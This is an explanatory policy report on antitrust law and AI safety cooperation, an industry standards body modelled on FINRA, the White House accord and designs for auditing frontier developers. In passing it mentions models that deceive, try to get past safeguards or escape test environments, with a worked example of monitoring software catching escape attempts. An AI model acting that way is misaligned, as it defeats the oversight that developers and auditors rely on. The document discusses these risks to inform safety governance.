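The subscribers may find it hard to prove that there was an agreement. Executives can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything, and courts do not treat it as a violation when rivals merely watch each other and act alike. The subscribers would also have to show that an agreement slowed development and that they lost something as a result. OpenAI paused some of its work in August, but that was after its own models had caused trouble and weeks before the essay. But if the case goes ahead, the subscribers may get to see private messages, which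 could reveal more than the public statements.

SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and take its part of the dispute to private arbitration. The subscribers opposed this in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November, a judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other companies (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision did not settle whether the companies had broken the law, and the case was still only a proposed class action.

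### Does uncertainty itself deter cooperation?

Felstead argues that antitrust law can prevent useful cooperation even when it is legal. A company has to consider the cost of years in court and the harm to its reputation, as well as its chance of losing. Federal officials can promise not to sue, but they cannot make that promise for state attorneys general or customers.

Suppose that testing unreleased models together would be worth $5 million to a company, but its lawyers see a 2% chance of it paying $600 million in triple damages. The expected cost is $12 million, so the company refuses, even though it would probably pay no damages. If the research act reduced the damages to $200 million, the expected cost would fall to $4 million and the project would be barely worthwhile. Legal fees would add to both expected costs.

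There is suggestive evidence that fear of competition law discourages developers from working together on safety. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 tests of each other's models to released ones because they feared regulators. Anthropic has told the government that clearer rules would help determine whether and how developers can work together on safety standards. Developers were also unsure how much they could tell each other about companies that copy their models. But a company that lobbies for an exemption has a reason to emphasise its legal fears, and OpenAI and Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from each other. Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service.

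Lawyers who think existing law is enough can point to what developers have already done. The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange jailbreaks under a written agreement, and Lehane described weeks of joint safety work without a waiver. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. If developers are as worried as Felstead believes, they could accept Woodward's offer of a meeting or ask for a business review letter.

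However, the lawsuit supports Felstead's warning in June that private class actions could deter developers regardless of what federal officials decided. Subscribers filed it within three months of his warning, over the companies' public statements. Even if the companies win, their lawyers will probably be more cautious about the next joint project.

Both sides are right about different agreements. Existing law seems clear enough for developers to agree on a common vocabulary, publish a test method and share information about flaws, and those who delay these steps for fear of antitrust law are being too cautious. A joint slowdown is probably illegal, which is a bigger problem than legal uncertainty. New guidelines could not fix this, because an agency cannot create an exemption that Congress has not passed. Guidance would help most with joint tests of unreleased models, where developers have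 a good legal argument but real doubts about whether the tests are allowed. A business review letter on one such test would be a sensible place to start.

Developers who want to slow down together need the government to take part. Congress could require a pause when a model crosses a set threshold. It could also amend the research act, as Felstead proposes, to permit pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a less familiar option, lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions it only as a subject for further work, but it comes close to the government mediation that Amodei asked for.

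### Cooperation under European law

AI developers that sell in the European Union must also comply with EU competition law, which has a safe harbour for joint research. The current version took effect in July 2023 and covers competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%. Companies that outgrow the limit because their project succeeds keep the protection for two more years. The leading developers together would probably exceed 25% from the start. Their project could still be legal, but they would have to judge for themselves whether its benefits outweighed its harm and whether it left enough competition. A common test could meet both conditions. An agreed slowdown by all the leading developers would have difficulty meeting the second, because it would leave little competition over the pace of development.

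European enforcers do not have to prove a formal agreement. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a senior European Commission official said in March 2026 that coordinated behaviour or an exchange of information can be enough. The official was talking about pricing software, but the principle would also apply to AI developers that told each other their release dates.

The EU requires more safety work by law than the US federal government does. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A developer that does these things is obeying the law rather than agreeing with its rivals, and developers who write a common method for meeting the requirements have a legitimate reason to work together. They would still have to keep prices and release dates out of their discussions.

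## Who would run a shared framework, and what would make developers follow it?

Someone has to keep a shared framework up to date and deal with developers that ignore it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning their own standards body, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors. As things stand, neither the body nor the auditors could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

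### Hassabis's proposal

The plan for a standards body grew out of *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Hassabis suggested that the United States create something like a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members. His model was FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers.

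The new body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold score. Any model above the threshold would count as frontier, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. All other models would be exempt. Developers would submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release, and testers would look for deception, attempts to get past safeguards, and dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

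Hassabis wanted frequent revisions, perhaps every quarter. The body would consult developers about its first tests and later write secret ones, so that companies could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown. Industry would provide most of the money, since expert staff and large-scale testing are expensive. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said independent members should hold most board seats and that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

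Thirty days is a short time to assess a model. OpenAI's staff had full access to the company's own model, Astra, and took 25 days to decide whether it had reached the Critical threshold. Because Hassabis wrote "up to" 30 days, a developer could also submit a model the day before release and still comply.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the proposal and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but wanted independent audits of compliance and a precise plan for making the rules mandatory.

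### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Trump administration considered setting up such a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first.

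OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead with it without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI but had not said how it would enforce its rules (Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

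The Authority does not appear to have launched. On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed a body modelled on FINRA among the ideas people had suggested. The next day, the three companies agreed to coordinate their safety controls through the Frontier Model Forum. They would have had less reason to do so if the Authority had been open.

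According to 李, the working group wants the Authority to:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certify auditors

The group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

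The candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. The group was also considering two scientific advisers, Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. It had not yet approached every candidate. Barnes and Christiano both know the subject very well, but each has a conflict of interest. Barnes would have to stay out of any decision to certify METR, and Christiano out of decisions about OpenAI.

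The founders also had not decided who could join. They did not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, but the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Those companies could then face tests that their competitors had written without them.

### What FINRA has that the Authority would lack

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and licenses people who sell securities, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. Its power comes from federal law, which generally requires firms that trade securities for the public to belong, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business.

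| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned in September |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | Undecided, but no law would require it |
| Fines | Yes | Not announced; a member could leave rather than pay |
| Expulsion | Closes most of the market to the firm | The developer could go on selling its models |
| Government supervision | The SEC approves its rules and hears appeals | None |

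Government supervision also makes FINRA's powers easier to defend in court, because the US Constitution limits the power Congress can give to a private organisation. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. Congress would therefore have trouble giving similar powers to an Authority that no agency supervised. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduces a paper by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas on whether an AI version of FINRA could survive such a challenge.

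Even with these powers, FINRA has a mixed record. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, as saying that its fines were too low and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply properly. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" to warn investors. It labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it has a commercial interest in finding bad brokers, but it used public records that others can check.

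FINRA's by-laws already require more public members than industry members on its board, so the majority-independent board that Hassabis wants would not be enough to prevent weak enforcement.

Bennett's complaint would apply to AI too. Suppose that skipping a safeguard saves a developer $60 million and the Authority has a 30% chance of noticing. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to make skipping it unprofitable. Keeping the model off the market would be a much stronger penalty, but only a government could impose it on a company that refused to cooperate.

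A voluntary body would have to rely on reputation. Hassabis told Axios that being classed as a frontier developer would carry prestige. That prestige might persuade a company to join, but it gives it little reason to stay after its model fails a test.

### The White House accord

The White House has its own arrangement with many of the same companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

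1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release, and prevent it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

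The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out that this promise could raise antitrust concerns, since subscribers were already suing several signatories over an alleged agreement to slow development.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies and agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

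| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a staff team to oversee the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for those controls into effect, and try to have the independent board committee meet to check compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies also have to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could spend January helping its client write the standards, but it would then be checking its own work.

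### Do six auditors need a common method?

If each company had its own auditor, outsiders could learn whether each company meets its own standards, but not which company is safer. Suppose two companies use software to catch models that try to escape from a test environment. Company A aims to catch 99% of attempts and company B aims for 80%. Each company's auditor stages 200 escape attempts.

| | Company A | Company B |
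|---|---|---|
| Company's own target | 99% | 80% |
| Attempts caught | 196 (98%) | 170 (85%) |
| Attempts missed | 4 | 30 |
| Auditor's conclusion | Below standard | Meets the standard |

Company B passes its audit even though its software missed more than seven times as many attempts. A company that wants a clean report also has an incentive to set itself an easy target and hire a lenient auditor. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors check the accounts against common accounting standards.

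The six companies seem aware of the problem. TNOnline's *EUA* reports that they emphasised the need for standards for auditing internal controls at the December meeting. They plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, although the forum's 2024–2025 annual report lists no board directors from Nvidia or xAI.

Auditors could run a small set of common tests, report the results in the same form and add tests of their own. Requiring a single method for every audit would go too far, because all six audits would then miss the same problems. The companies' controls also differ, so each auditor needs some freedom to look for weaknesses that a standard test would not find. In the example, a common rule to publish the percentage of attempts caught would be enough to show that company A's software works better.

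### A consortium that includes independent evaluators

Auditors could help write these common tests. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a consortium of developers and independent evaluators. It would coordinate risk assessments, produce standards and help organise a common response when an assessment revealed a danger. The proposal also covers how to prioritise assessments and accredit evaluators.

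Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought the existing evaluators were too few, not independent enough and poorly coordinated. In September 2023 they could list only six outside organisations publicly known to assess large-scale AI risks. They also worried about races to the bottom and barriers to sharing knowledge.

A central consortium would save a good deal of negotiation. If six developers, ten evaluators and five regulators each dealt separately with every member of the other two groups, they would need 60 + 30 + 50 = 140 working relationships. If each dealt only with the consortium, they would need 21.

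The consortium could also make evaluators more independent if it assigned them to developers and paid them from a common fund. A developer could then no longer replace an evaluator that reported bad news. But evaluators themselves gain work and influence when the rules require more testing. Some contributors to the 2023 proposal worked for Apollo Research or SaferAI, which assess AI models or developers' safety policies. Unless a law required developers to take part, they could still leave or refuse evaluators access.

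The planned Standards Authority has taken up the idea of accrediting auditors. It would move closer to the 2023 design if evaluators could also vote on the tests and developers did not control the budget.

### A public regulator that adopts an industry method

A government could require developers to use a method without writing it. In derivatives markets, regulators already require dealers to post collateral, and the dealers' trade body maintains the formula for calculating it. An AI regulator could set a limit on risk and accept a shared framework as one way for developers to show they are within that limit.

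The United States has parts of such a system. According to Crowell & Moring, Illinois law includes safety audits, and new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors. In late October, Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the accord's principles, including internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent evaluation. If it passed, it would impose legal duties on developers in areas where they have so far made only promises.

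Dario Amodei outlined a stricter law on 30 November. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models, and the government could block any it judged unsafe. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that states could set tougher rules than the federal minimum, and that companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules, so a shared framework would not protect them from lawsuits. Some members of Congress want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

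The government may not yet have the expertise to do this well. Frazier argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks or judging the developers' safeguards. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Kahn reports that the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had worked for Anthropic. A regulator that rejects everyone who has worked for a developer will have trouble hiring people who understand frontier models.

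In June the government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. But it had no established rules for lifting the order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' release, according to Axios. With an agreed test method, both sides would have known what the company had to prove.

### The three designs compared

| | Body run by developers | Consortium with independent evaluators | Public regulator that adopts an industry method |
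|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strongest | Strong, if evaluators get enough access | Weak at present |
| Independence | Weak, since members pay for the body that judges them | Better, if no developer chooses its own evaluator | Strongest towards industry, but open to political pressure |
| Access for small and open-weight developers | Depends on the founders | Depends on fees and votes | Usually a legal right to comment on rules and challenge them |
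| Speed of revision | Fast | Slower, because more parties must agree | Slow if the law contains the tests, faster if the regulator only approves updates |
| Sanctions | Loss of membership | Loss of membership or accreditation | Fines and blocked releases |

No single design does well on every criterion, but designs can be combined. A consortium could write and update the tests, while a public regulator could set the limit on acceptable risk and punish developers that exceed it. This would also avoid the antitrust problem that arises when competitors agree on a common threshold for release.

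The details of the law would determine whether the tests could keep up with the models. If Congress wrote particular benchmarks into a statute, developers might have to keep running them long after every model could pass. If the regulator approved updates instead, a consortium that revised its tests every quarter would need a shorter notice period than the derivatives dealers' 60 days. It would probably also need an emergency procedure for newly discovered dangers.

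### Would the leading developers write rules to suit themselves?

Critics of the Standards Authority, among them the head of the smaller developer Cohere, fear that a few large companies will use safety rules to keep out competitors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process. Start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. For example, a $5 million assessment would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 10% for a start-up with $50 million.

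Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier answers part of this objection. But whoever chooses the benchmarks also decides which companies are exempt, and the founders could set the threshold just low enough to include a rival. They could also write rules that only closed models can meet. Hassabis expects developers to help fix critical weaknesses found after release, but a developer of open-weight models cannot recall or repair copies people have already downloaded. A fair rule would instead require such a developer to do more testing before release.

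The leading developers' knowledge is a good reason to consult them on the tests, but it does not justify giving them control. They see their models months before outsiders do and have the computing power to run large experiments, so they can argue that nobody else knows enough to write the tests. But METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring once it had access to the company's systems, so outsiders can acquire much of the missing knowledge if developers give them access. Hassabis himself wants the body to become capable of writing tests without the developers' help.

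Developers could propose tests and criticise drafts, while independent evaluators and members of the public held most of the votes. The body running the framework could publish its reasons for choosing each threshold and charge fees in proportion to revenue. The founders would still have influence, particularly if they provided most of the money, but these rules would make it easier to see when a test served a company's interests better than the public's.

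Fair rules would still fail if a dangerous developer stayed outside the system. Amodei has argued that the public is at risk if even one company abandons its voluntary commitments. A law that made testing a condition of selling in the United States would cover foreign developers that wanted American customers. As Kahn notes, it would not cover a model that another government built for its own military, so dealing with that danger would also require agreements with other countries.
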